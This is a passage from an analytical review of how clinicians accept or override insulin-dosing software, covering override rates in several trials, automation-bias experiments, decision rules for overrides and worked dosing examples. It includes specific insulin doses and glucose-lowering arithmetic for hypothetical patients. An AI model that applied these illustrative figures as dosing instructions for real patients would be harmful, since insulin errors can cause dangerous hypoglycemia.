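Two small trials in intensive care give more detail on overrides. Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, tested Space GlucoseControl, which calculates an insulin rate and sets the pump once the nurse confirms it, on 40 patients in Graz and Zurich. Penning, Le Compte and colleagues (2012), in *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, tested a version of STAR on nine patients in Liège for about a day each. The table compares both trials with LOGIC-2, Vanderbilt and the GlucoTab pilot that Aberer and colleagues ran on a diabetes ward.

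| Software | Who could override | Recommendations | Acceptance rate | Share of overrides that lowered the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC-Insulin (LOGIC-2) | Nurses | about 20,900 | 98.2% | not reported |
| Vanderbilt's program | Nurses | 179,452 | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Space GlucoseControl | Nurses | 3,285 | 98.2% | 92% |
| STAR, Liège pilot | Nurses | 91 | 88% as reported, 75% recalculated | 65% |
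| GlucoTab, total daily dose | Physicians | not reported | 94.2% | not reported |
| GlucoTab, basal doses | Nurses | not reported | 99.5% | not reported |
| GlucoTab, mealtime and correction doses | Nurses | not reported | 85.0% | most |

Nurses overrode 25% of STAR's recommendations, not the 12% that Penning and colleagues report. Their tables list 23 overrides among 91 recommendations, but they seem to have divided 23 by 194, the number of hours the patients spent on the program. Correcting this lowers STAR's acceptance rate from 88% to about 75%, the lowest in the table. This rate is also the least certain, because the study had only nine patients and two of them accounted for 14 of the 23 overrides.

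Penning and colleagues list each of those overrides, which support the Vanderbilt researchers' finding about dose size. The nurses moved the program's more extreme rates toward the middle. Eleven of the overridden recommendations were for more than 3 units an hour, and the nurses lowered all eleven, in one case from 6 units to 3. Five others were for no insulin, and each time the nurse gave between half a unit and one unit an hour. Penning and colleagues attribute this to some "lack of trust" and doubt that overriding the program improved control, since glucose had been higher and more variable under the hospital's own dosing the day before.

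One of the two patients with the most overrides was eating small meals, which the program did not handle automatically, according to Penning and colleagues. Staff failed to enter one of those meals. Some of the overrides may therefore have been reasonable responses to food, though another patient ate more and had only two overrides.

In Graz and Zurich, nurses lowered the dose in 54 of their 59 overrides. Some thought a change was too small to be worth making and stopped the infusion instead of running it at 0.6 units an hour. Others thought the dose was too big and gave 5 units an hour instead of 15, and some simply felt uneasy.

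In the GlucoTab pilot, nurses accepted nearly all of the program's basal doses but only 85% of its mealtime and correction doses. The likely reason is that a nurse giving a mealtime injection can see the patient and the tray, while the program has only the meal schedule. But Aberer and colleagues do not report the nurses' reasons, and fear of fast-acting insulin could explain the difference just as well. They describe the nurses' changes as small, with a median reduction of 2 units. For the 80 kg patient in the earlier example, though, 2 units would lower glucose by 112 mg/dL, enough to turn a normal reading into a dangerous one.

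These rates can't be compared directly. An infusion program makes a recommendation about every two hours, and many of these are to leave the infusion rate alone or change it slightly. Nurses will accept most of those whatever they think of the software. A ward program recommends a few injections a day, and for some of them the nurse has to take a meal into account. The Graz ward also specialized in diabetes, so its nurses may have been more willing to disagree with the software than nurses elsewhere. Two of Aberer's coauthors work for the company that makes GlucoTab.

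A high acceptance rate also does not mean that clinicians trust the program. After the Space GlucoseControl trial, Amrein and colleagues asked the nurses about its reliability. In Graz, 64% of those who answered said they trusted it completely, compared with 11% in Zurich, yet the two units did not differ significantly in how often nurses overrode it. Other explanations are possible, since only about half of the nurses returned the questionnaire, and in Zurich a dedicated study nurse ran the system during the day. Still, the acceptance rates alone would not have shown that most of the Zurich nurses who answered disliked the system.

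### Overrides of maximum-dose alerts

Many electronic prescribing systems show an alert when a clinician orders more than a preset maximum of a drug. Overrides of these alerts are a different kind from those in LOGIC-2, and the results look like the opposite. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* (2019) summarizes a study by Wong and colleagues of such alerts in intensive care. Clinicians overrode the alert for insulin more often than for any other drug. Across all drugs, the researchers considered almost 90% of the overrides clinically appropriate.

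A fixed maximum dose works poorly for insulin because patients need such different amounts. In Amrein's trial, patients' average requirements ranged from 18 to 360 units a day. An alert set at 100 units a day would go off repeatedly for the patient who needed 360 and would miss a fivefold overdose in the patient who needed 18.

A clinician needs much less evidence to be right in overriding a maximum-dose alert than in overriding LOGIC-Insulin. Overriding the alert keeps a dose that somebody has already chosen for that patient, against a limit that may take no account of the patient, whereas overriding LOGIC-Insulin replaces a dose calculated from the patient's own readings. The difference between 90% appropriate and 10% justified therefore doesn't show that clinicians are good at overriding one kind of software and bad at overriding the other, and a hospital that reports one override rate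 for both will learn very little from it.

The alert figures should concern designers of dosing software, because a nurse who has correctly dismissed nine insulin alerts may well dismiss the tenth without reading it. Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals need more intelligent dosing support to balance safety against alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts that are usually wrong.

### Eight rejections in 760

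In the iNCDSS trial, physicians accepted 752 of 760 recommendations, or 98.9% (*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*). Nobody knows how many of the 760 were bad. If 8 were, a physician who investigated every dose and rejected exactly those 8 would have the same acceptance rate as one who paid no attention and rejected 8 at random.

| | Bad doses rejected | Bad doses given | Good doses rejected | Acceptance rate |
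|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful physician | 8 | 0 | 0 | 98.9% |
| Random physician (average) | 0.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 98.9% |

The physician who overrides at random can expect to catch 8 × 8 ÷ 760, or about 0.08 bad doses, and has a 92% chance of catching none. This physician has the same acceptance rate as the careful one, who protects every patient.

The reason is that the acceptance rate combines two quantities that ought to stay separate:

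A = 1 − (h + f) ÷ N

An acceptance rate of 98.9% here means that clinicians rejected 8 recommendations, but it doesn't show how many of those 8 were bad. Judging how well clinicians check the advice requires knowing the share of bad recommendations they reject and the share of good ones they reject. The first measures protection against commission errors. The second is related to under-reliance, although a clinician's own dose may sometimes be as good as the one it replaces.

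Even a low acceptance rate wouldn't rule out automation bias. A nurse might cut every large dose out of habit and accept every moderate one without thinking. The hospital would record many overrides, but the nurse would still give 5 units an hour to a patient whose feed had stopped.

Counts of overrides do not include errors of omission. In the only episode of severe hypoglycemia in Amrein's trial, the patient's glucose was 117 mg/dL when the program advised keeping the insulin at 6.4 units an hour and measuring again in four hours. The nurse felt uneasy and took a reading after 90 minutes, but did not enter the result of 81 mg/dL, and the infusion continued. By the scheduled measurement, glucose had fallen to 38 mg/dL.

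Glucose had fallen by 36 mg/dL in 90 minutes. At that rate it would have dropped below 40 mg/dL less than two hours after the extra reading, well before the next scheduled one. Amrein and colleagues think the program would almost certainly have stopped the insulin if the nurse had entered the extra reading of 81 mg/dL. They blame the four-hour interval first, but also conclude that letting users override the program may be crucial. The trial's statistics still count this episode toward the 98.2% because the nurse followed the recommendation.

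### The data that would tell good checking from bad

Researchers can't tell whether a physician overrides advice carefully or at random unless they know which recommendations were bad, including those that clinicians accepted. They could mix all the overridden recommendations with a random sample of accepted ones and ask specialists to judge them. The specialists should see only what the clinician could have known at the time, not whether the clinician accepted the advice or what happened to the patient. Otherwise, a low glucose reading an hour later could make a reasonable dose look wrong.

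The sample of accepted doses would have to be large. Suppose specialists reviewed 300 of the roughly 20,500 recommendations that nurses accepted in LOGIC-2 and found nothing wrong with any of them. By a standard rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be about 200 bad doses. After 3,000 faultless reviews, there could still be 20 bad doses, more than the 14 overrides that Dubois and colleagues call justified. The published acceptance rate would be the same whether the nurses had caught 14 of 34 bad doses, which is less than half, or all 14 of 14.

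A hospital could collect several other things more cheaply:

- the dose recommended and the dose given, for every recommendation and not only for overrides
- the clinician's reason for an override, recorded at the time
- any fact behind that reason that the program lacked, such as a stopped feed or an uneaten meal
- what the clinician looked at before confirming, and any extra glucose reading
- the glucose readings and food that followed

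None of these is enough alone. Response time can mislead, since a nurse who confirms a dose in two seconds may have checked the patient before opening the program, and one who takes a minute may have been answering the phone. A recorded reason may be whichever option came first on the menu. Together, they would show whether clinicians tend to override when something at the bedside has changed or just when the recommended dose is large. Experiments with planted errors avoid much of this work because the researchers know in advance which advice is wrong.

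Published studies seldom report how often clinicians override insulin software. *Electronic Glycemic Management Systems Versus Conventional Insulin Infusion Protocols in Diabetic Ketoacidosis* (Bhat, Zaman and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed seven non-randomized studies of 3,874 hospital patients, which compared software such as Glucommander, EndoTool and GlucoStabilizer with conventional insulin protocols. None of the studies reported how often staff adhered to the full protocol, and the three that mentioned overrides or other departures from it gave no rate.

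Those three studies show why an override rate alone would not have been enough. At one hospital, staff could change the number the program used to represent a patient's insulin sensitivity. A nurse could then accept the resulting dose recommendation, so the intervention might never appear as an override. In another study, patients in either group may have received single doses ordered outside the program or protocol, which the hospital's data system could not track.

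At the third hospital, GlucoStabilizer could recommend stopping insulin once glucose had fallen far enough. Patients with ketoacidosis may still need insulin at that point to clear the acid from their blood, so the hospital told staff to ignore a recommendation of 0 units an hour if the acidosis persisted, and to continue at 0.3 units an hour. Nurses who followed this instruction were right to override the program, but each override would have lowered its acceptance rate.

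The missing counts also make the main results harder to explain. Bhat and colleagues found no clear difference in how quickly ketoacidosis resolved, but the odds of recorded severe hypoglycemia were 86% lower with software. They rate that evidence as very low certainty, partly because the groups differed in other ways and partly because more frequent or better-documented readings could change how many episodes a hospital records. If the benefit is real, it could come from the program's doses, from nurses who corrected those doses, or from better-timed glucose readings. In the one study that measured timing, staff took 80.7% of readings on schedule with the software and 52.6% with the paper protocol.

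## Whether clinicians notice when the advice is wrong

People who want clinicians to check every dose must assume that clinicians can usually tell a bad recommendation from a good one, which supporters of automatic dosing doubt. Researchers can settle the question with experiments in which they plant wrong advice and count how many people act on it, but they can't settle it with override counts.

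No published experiment appears to have tested whether clinicians notice incorrect advice about insulin doses. The closest evidence comes from studies of other drugs, mammograms and diagnoses, and their results vary widely.

### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Only one drug in each case was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software gave an alert about the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. For the remaining three, the students worked without alerts. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the built-in drug reference.

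| Share of cases in which the student | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| left out a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

When the alerts were wrong, omission errors were more common than commission errors, but even without software the students missed about half of the dangerous drugs. Compared with no software, wrong alerts raised omission errors by about 29 percentage points and commission errors by about 57. Each commission error meant withholding a drug, which may feel safer than giving one. A nurse who follows wrong insulin advice has to inject the dose, and might hesitate more.

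These figures don't mean that the students would have been better off without software. If the alerts failed for a share *w* of the dangerous drugs, students would miss this percentage of them:

8.3 + 69.5*w*

That miss rate stays below the 49.1% they missed unaided until *w* reaches about 0.59, so even quite poor software would have helped them catch dangerous drugs. An experienced prescriber who misses few errors unaided has much less to gain, and might do worse even with software that seldom fails.

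The students also overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of cases. Some said the dose was the patient's usual one, a reason a nurse could just as easily give for insulin.

### Doses in simulated intensive care

Doctors judging doses of drugs they knew well did much better. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose hourly rates for intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

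The doctors saw a recommendation only after choosing their own doses. The researchers had written it, but the doctors believed it came from an AI system. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two contained extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors could then revise their doses, and they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

Doctors in the study would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% given for unsafe recommendations in the study's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation themselves. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have stopped those recommendations.

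Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who glanced at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. But they did not look more at the explanations on that screen or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient. They probably judged the advice by comparing it with the dose they had just chosen. This works well if the doctor's own dose is sound and the advised dose is very different.

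The experiment also made errors easy to catch because the doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. They also note that intensive-care doctors usually set a target and let nurses adjust the rate, as with insulin, so the study did not test the nurses who would do most of the dosing.

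The 29% rejection rate for safe advice matters as much as the 83%, because a clinician who rejects that much safe advice will catch more unsafe advice than one who rejects almost nothing, even if both are equally good at telling the two apart. Nurses in LOGIC-2 overrode only about 2% of recommendations, and physicians in the iNCDSS trial rejected about 1%.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments in psychology, gives a rough idea of how much more. It assumes that every recommendation arouses some level of suspicion, and that the clinician rejects those above a threshold. Levels of suspicion form one bell curve for safe advice and another, further up the scale, for unsafe advice. The distance *d* between the curves measures how well the clinician tells them apart. With *z* converting a share into standard deviations from the average, the London doctors' results give:

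*d* = *z*(0.83) − *z*(0.29) ≈ 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5

Suppose the same doctors raised their threshold until they rejected only 2% of safe recommendations. The share of unsafe ones they caught would then follow from:

*z*(caught) = *z*(0.02) + 1.5 ≈ −2.05 + 1.5 = −0.55

This corresponds to about 29%. If they rejected only 1% of safe recommendations, they would catch about 20% of the unsafe ones.

The calculation is only an illustration. Doctors disagree about sepsis doses far more than nurses are likely to disagree about a small change in an insulin rate, so the nurses in LOGIC-2 may have had less reason to reject good advice. If so, they could override 2% of recommendations and still catch more errors than calculated. But a hospital can't assume that staff who accept 98% of recommended doses would also catch 83% of the bad ones.

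### Ignoring, relying, considering and negotiating

Clinicians can also follow part of a recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they treated real sepsis cases on a computer with advice from an existing AI model. The researchers describe four patterns of response:

- Clinicians who **ignored** the advice did not let it affect any decision.
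- Clinicians who **relied** on it accepted some part of it in every decision.
- Clinicians who **considered** it either took or overrode each recommendation as a whole.
- Clinicians who **negotiated** with it followed some parts and adjusted, rejected or delayed others.

Suppose a program advises 5 units of insulin an hour and another glucose reading in two hours. A nurse who negotiates might accept the rate but take the reading after 30 minutes. The hospital's statistics would record an accepted dose, even though the nurse had protected the patient in case the dose was wrong. However, the study can't show which pattern catches the most errors, because nobody knew the best treatment for the sepsis cases.

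Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the advice but did not seem to change how often they agreed with it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result in 86 intensive-care doctors who prescribed fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure on a computer. An AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. Showing the doctors what their peers had prescribed shifted it by 70, which was not statistically significant.

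The doctors' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice, so asking staff whether they rely on the software is a poor way to find out.

### Mammograms and chatbot diagnoses

Experts can follow wrong advice even when the evidence is in front of them. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

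| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Each group's drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may overstate the harm from the wrong ones, because the right ones may have helped. Sánchez treats the experiment as preliminary evidence that needs confirmation.

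Similar errors happen outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, tested whether training protects doctors against a chatbot's mistakes. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

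Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, the loss in the cases with errors could have been about 28 points. It may have been larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

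The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether these physicians would have done better on their own. A course on AI's weaknesses did not fully protect them from being influenced by wrong advice. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but even if a newer one made fewer mistakes, those mistakes would not necessarily be easier to spot.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later randomized study from September 2026, also reports signs of over-reliance. It used spoken consultations instead of written cases, and physicians received suggestions while they were still gathering information.

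### When doctors reject the advice

Under-reliance is harder to demonstrate because researchers must know that the rejected advice was better. *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes* (Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing it. The researchers built an AI model that recommends combinations of diabetes drugs, then showed 12 general practitioners and 12 endocrinologists the records of 18 patients for whom the model's advice departed from the guidelines. For example, the model might advise replacing insulin with another drug or stopping it altogether.

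The doctors often found the advice reasonable but did not routinely follow it. They worried about cost and side effects, and preferred to reduce insulin gradually. For patients whose glucose was still high, general practitioners thought stopping insulin was appropriate only in palliative care. Lozhkina and colleagues found no significant link between whether doctors accepted the advice and either the patient's daily insulin dose or the doctor's specialty, but with only 24 doctors in the study, they could easily have missed one.

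These rejections should not be called under-reliance. In past records, patients met their goals for glucose and weight in 65% of cases when their treatment matched the model's advice (22 of 34) and in 54% when it matched the guidelines (20 of 37), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model also did not account for drug doses, which a doctor who wanted to reduce insulin slowly would have been considering.

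Better evidence of under-reliance comes from diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access may have helped so little because some physicians rejected good answers and others didn't ask the right questions. Only the first problem would apply to insulin dosing, because a nurse using dosing software doesn't have to write a question.

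### Experience, workload and the difficulty of checking

Junior clinicians and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than experts do, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. The mammography experiment fits this, but the dosing experiments show little difference by experience. In Festor's simulation, junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than senior doctors did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues found almost no relation between years of experience and how closely doctors followed the AI.

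Junior doctors in Festor's simulation could also protect themselves by asking for a second opinion, which they did in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. A surgical ward at night may have nobody to ask. The staff who most need help with insulin are therefore likely to be more vulnerable to wrong advice than the junior doctors in the simulation, even if they are equally cautious.

The evidence on workload is inconsistent. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) lists high workload, complex tasks and time constraints among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that recent reviews also find more automation bias under time pressure, including among experienced practitioners. Yet Lyell and colleagues found no effect on the bias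 when they interrupted students with a dose calculation in some cases and gave them almost three times as much information in others.

That result is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter. Students without alerts missed about as many dangerous drugs in the long cases as in the short ones, so the extra information doesn't seem to have made the task much harder. After an interruption, they could see their half-finished prescription on the screen and resume it. Resuming is harder for a nurse who is called away from one patient's insulin to another patient's cardiac arrest.

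The difficulty of checking probably matters more. The 2026 review reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. But Lyell's students acted on most of the false alerts even though they could open the drug reference from the alert itself. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers call this looking but not seeing. Because it happens, a record of which screens a nurse opened doesn't prove that the nurse checked the dose.

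### What carries over to insulin

Automation bias should be weaker when an insulin dose is wrong by a large amount, because clinicians can compare it with the doses they usually give. A nurse who usually gives 7 units has a reason to question 70, just as the doctors in Festor's study questioned extreme doses of noradrenaline. The Vanderbilt overrides suggest that this comparison gives little protection against moderate errors.

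A scale also lets a clinician be partly misled. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of advice with this formula:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)

A result of 0 means that the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means that the clinician accepted it completely. For the patient whose weight someone entered in pounds, the program advises 16 units instead of 7. A nurse who had 7 units in mind might find 16 too high and settle on 11. The influence is then (11 − 7) ÷ (16 − 7), or 0.44. The hospital would count this as an override, but the patient gets 4 units too many, enough to lower glucose by 224 mg/dL by the earlier rule. In Festor's simulation, this measure did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, even though the doctors said they would stop most of the unsafe recommendations.

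Feedback within hours should weaken automation bias. A nurse running an insulin infusion sees the next glucose reading on the same shift, whereas a mammogram reader may wait years to learn about a missed cancer. On an ordinary ward, however, the day nurse may give the evening injection and go home before the night nurse finds the low reading. It is also hard to learn from one result, because a patient who eats a large dessert may not have a low reading after an overdose, and a patient who vomits may have one after an appropriate dose.

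The one experiment that deliberately gave wrong insulin advice suggests that even clear feedback has limits, though its participants were not clinicians. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 Dutch adults to imagine they had type 1 diabetes and choose a higher or lower dose than usual. They practiced on 18 situations and learned after each whether they had chosen correctly. The program was right two-thirds of the time. Its errors came from slightly wrong thresholds, such as lowering the dose for exercise longer than 20 minutes when the experiment's correct threshold was 17.

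Participants later estimated the program's accuracy at 75% on average, although it was 67%. Those who saw explanations followed the advice more often than those who did not, but their decisions were no more likely to be correct. Nurses know far more about insulin than these volunteers did, but they get much less clear feedback.

Feedback may also lead clinicians to rely too little on the software. Severe hypoglycemia alarms ward staff far more than a reading of 230 mg/dL does, so nurses may learn to reduce doses that were correct.

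Repetition should strengthen the bias, because a nurse who has confirmed hundreds of good doses has little reason to expect a bad one. The experiments can't show how strong this effect is, because errors were so common in them. Half of the alert sets in Lyell's study were wrong, as were a third of the recommendations in Festor's and 30% of the mammogram suggestions. If one insulin dose in 1,000 were wrong, a nurse who confirmed ten a shift would see a bad one about once every 100 shifts. Participants who saw an error every few cases had far more reason to be suspicious, so the experiments may overstate how many errors a ward nurse would catch.

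Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. Patients can still be safer with the more accurate program. Suppose one program gives 100 bad doses in every 1,000 and nurses catch 80% of them, so 20 reach patients. Another gives only 1 bad dose in 1,000, but nurses trust it so much that they catch only 20% of its errors. On average, 0.8 bad doses in every 1,000 then reach patients. Supporters of the software can fairly say that programs should be compared by how many bad doses reach patients, provided that the more accurate program stays that accurate when the hospital starts using it on different patients.

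Repetition does help in one way, because a nurse who gave a patient 7 units yesterday will find 16 units strange today. This is useful on a ward where patients stay for a week and staff see them every day, but hardly at all on the day of admission, when an error in the patient's weight does the most harm.

Automation bias should also be stronger when the arithmetic takes longer to check, especially on a busy shift. The effect will probably be greatest with learned systems. A nurse with a calculator can work out a correction dose by the 1800 rule in under a minute, but nobody at the bedside can work through RL-DITR's simulations by hand.

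## Which facts justify an override

People on all three sides want the patient to get the dose that is likely to do the least harm. They disagree about who can judge that best. A rule that all of them could accept is that a clinician should override the software when, given everything known at the time, the expected harm of the advised dose exceeds that of the alternative:

E[harm of advised dose | K] > E[harm of alternative | K]

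K stands for everything known, and E for the average over what might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

Take the 80 kg patient again, with a reading of 250 mg/dL before lunch and an advised dose of 7 units, 5 for the meal and 2 as a correction. The patient feels queasy and may not eat. Let *p* be the chance that lunch goes uneaten, *L* the harm of giving 7 units without lunch, and *H* the harm of giving only the 2-unit correction when the patient does eat. The nurse should then give 2 units when

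*pL* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

If a dangerous low is nine times as bad as an afternoon of high glucose, the threshold for an override is a probability of one in ten; if it is three times as bad, the threshold is one in four. Two careful nurses who agree about the patient's appetite can still disagree about the dose because one fears hypoglycemia more.

The nurse has a better option than either dose, which is to give 2 units now and the other 5 once the patient has eaten. Insulin given after a meal acts a little late, but this plan avoids both larger harms. The comparison should always be with the best available alternative, which may be to wait, measure again or phone someone.

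"Everything known" includes the software's record, because a difference between a nurse's figure and the program's shows only that at least one of them is wrong. It also includes the factors the program's calculation already covers. The São Paulo calculator lowers this patient's lunchtime dose from 7 units to 5.5 for old age and poor kidney function. A nurse who notices the same two risk factors and cuts the dose again in the same proportion would count them twice and give about 4.3 units.

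### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' judgment with simple statistical rules, gives the classic example of a fact that justifies overriding a formula. Suppose a formula based on traits such as age and introversion gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with 90%. The formula may be excellent, but broken legs are so rare that whoever built it had no reason to include them.

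Most differences between patients don't change the right dose, so an override needs more support than the objection that every patient is different. Some psychologists of Meehl's time made a similar objection to group statistics. Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. In Meehl's example, the broken leg justifies an override because anyone can verify it and work out its effect without a theory of the professor's personality. A cancelled lunch meets the same standard, unlike a feeling that the patient is "brittle".

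People tend to think they have found a fact that justifies an override more often than they really have. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reported that when clinicians could overrule a statistical prediction, their mistaken corrections outnumbered their good ones.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 advised doses are wrong for a reason a nurse could notice. The nurses become suspicious of 80 of these, but also of 5% of the 9,900 good doses, which is 495. Only 80 of their 575 suspicions, or 14%, are correct. If they override whenever they are suspicious, they change 495 good doses to fix 80 bad ones. If they check each suspicion first, they can fix most of the 80 and leave the good doses unchanged.

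The 1989 finding may apply less strongly to insulin. Much of the research concerned psychological predictions, where clinicians seldom learn whether they were right. Missed meals are also much more common among hospital patients than broken legs are among professors. The override counts don't resolve this, because it is unclear how many of the overrides were sensible.

### Three cases with the same 7 units

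In the first case, the hospital cancels lunch because the patient needs a scan. Five of the 7 units now have no food to cover, so only the 2-unit correction remains. For patients who eat little or nothing, the American Diabetes Association prefers basal insulin, with or without correction doses. The calculator that Toyoshima and colleagues built likewise withdraws the mealtime insulin and keeps the basal and correction doses once the user enters that the patient is fasting.

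If somebody updated the meal field, the program would therefore recommend the same dose as the nurse. Updating it is better than just giving 2 units because it also protects the patient at the next dose. Someone who favors following the software could reasonably call this a data-entry correction rather than an override, but someone who favors checking every dose would answer that the nurse still had to notice the missing tray.

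The case is much worse if the nurse injected the 7 units ten minutes before the cancellation. The Austrian hospital guideline *Diabetesmanagement im Krankenhaus (Update 2026)* (Mader, Aberer and colleagues) gives a rule of thumb that 10 grams of carbohydrate raise glucose by 25–50 mg/dL. The 5 uncovered units would lower this patient's glucose by about 280 mg/dL. Offsetting that would take roughly 56 to 112 grams of carbohydrate, or two to four glasses of juice over the next few hours. A patient who has to fast would need the sugar through a vein. This is a good reason to follow the guideline's advice to inject mealtime insulin immediately before the meal, when the nurse can see the food.

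In the second case, the reading is doubtful. Perhaps the meter showed 130 an hour ago, the patient has eaten nothing since, and there is fruit juice on their fingers. If the true value is 140, the right dose is 5 units for lunch and no correction. By the 1800 rule, the 2 extra units would lower glucose to about 28. If the true value is 250, repeating the test prolongs the high glucose by a few minutes. The nurse should wash the patient's finger and repeat the test before giving any insulin.

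The American Diabetes Association considers it best practice to repeat any finger-prick test whose result doesn't fit the patient's condition. If the second result is similar, it recommends a laboratory test. This is needed because poor circulation, swelling, anemia and several common hospital drugs can distort both finger-prick readings in the same way.

A reading can also be accurate but badly timed. *A Pilot Study on the Evaluation of an Inpatient Glycaemic Management Protocol*, a 2026 study of tube-fed patients in Singapore, notes that glucose can look too high only because staff measured it right after a feed. Repeating the test immediately would confirm the number, so the nurse has to ask when the patient was last fed. If earlier mealtime insulin is about to bring the glucose down, a correction dose would give the patient too much insulin.

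In the third case, the only reason for doubt is that 7 units looks like a lot to a nurse who usually gives 3 or 4. The nurse should check the weight, the reading, the meal and any insulin still acting. According to Mader and colleagues, most patients start on about 0.3–0.5 units per kilogram a day, and starting doses above 0.6–0.8 carry up to three times the risk of hypoglycemia. This patient's 32 units a day come to 0.4 units per kilogram, which is within the usual starting range.

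The same check would catch a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms, because the resulting dose of 70 units a day is 0.88 units per kilogram for a patient who actually weighs 80 kg. The check works only if the nurse divides the dose by a weight from outside the program.

The next fact to consider is the trend. If the reading before breakfast was 330 and the nurse gave a large correction then, glucose may still be falling at 250, and the breakfast insulin may still be acting. If it was 180, glucose has risen despite the breakfast dose, which supports giving all 7 units. The American Diabetes Association cites evidence that a fasting value below 100 predicts hypoglycemia within the next 24 hours, so a morning reading of 95 is a reason to review the basal dose, even though the reading looks fine.

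If the inputs and the trend hold, the nurse should give the 7 units. Giving 5 units "to be safe" would leave glucose about 112 mg/dL higher than planned, roughly where it started.

The three views differ most when a clinician disagrees with the software but can't explain why. Those who favor the default would follow the software. Those who want a clinician's check might say that an experienced nurse who is still uneasy has noticed something they can't name, and should be able to get a second opinion. With automatic dosing, nobody would review the dose unless it reached a preset limit. Choosing among these views requires knowing how reliably an unexplained disagreement indicates a wrong dose.

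### Weighing two estimates

Statistics has a standard answer for two estimates of the same quantity. Suppose that the software's typical error is *s* and the clinician's is *c*, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The most accurate combined dose is then a weighted average in which the software's weight is

*w* = *c*² ÷ (*s*² + *c*²)

and the clinician gets the rest. This weight makes the combined squared error, *w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*c*², as small as possible. Two equally accurate estimates get half the weight each.

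In the test of RL-DITR against an expert panel, the average error was 1.18 units for the software, 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. The software's weight is therefore

Junior physician: 1.46² ÷ (1.18² + 1.46²) = 2.13 ÷ 3.52 ≈ 0.6

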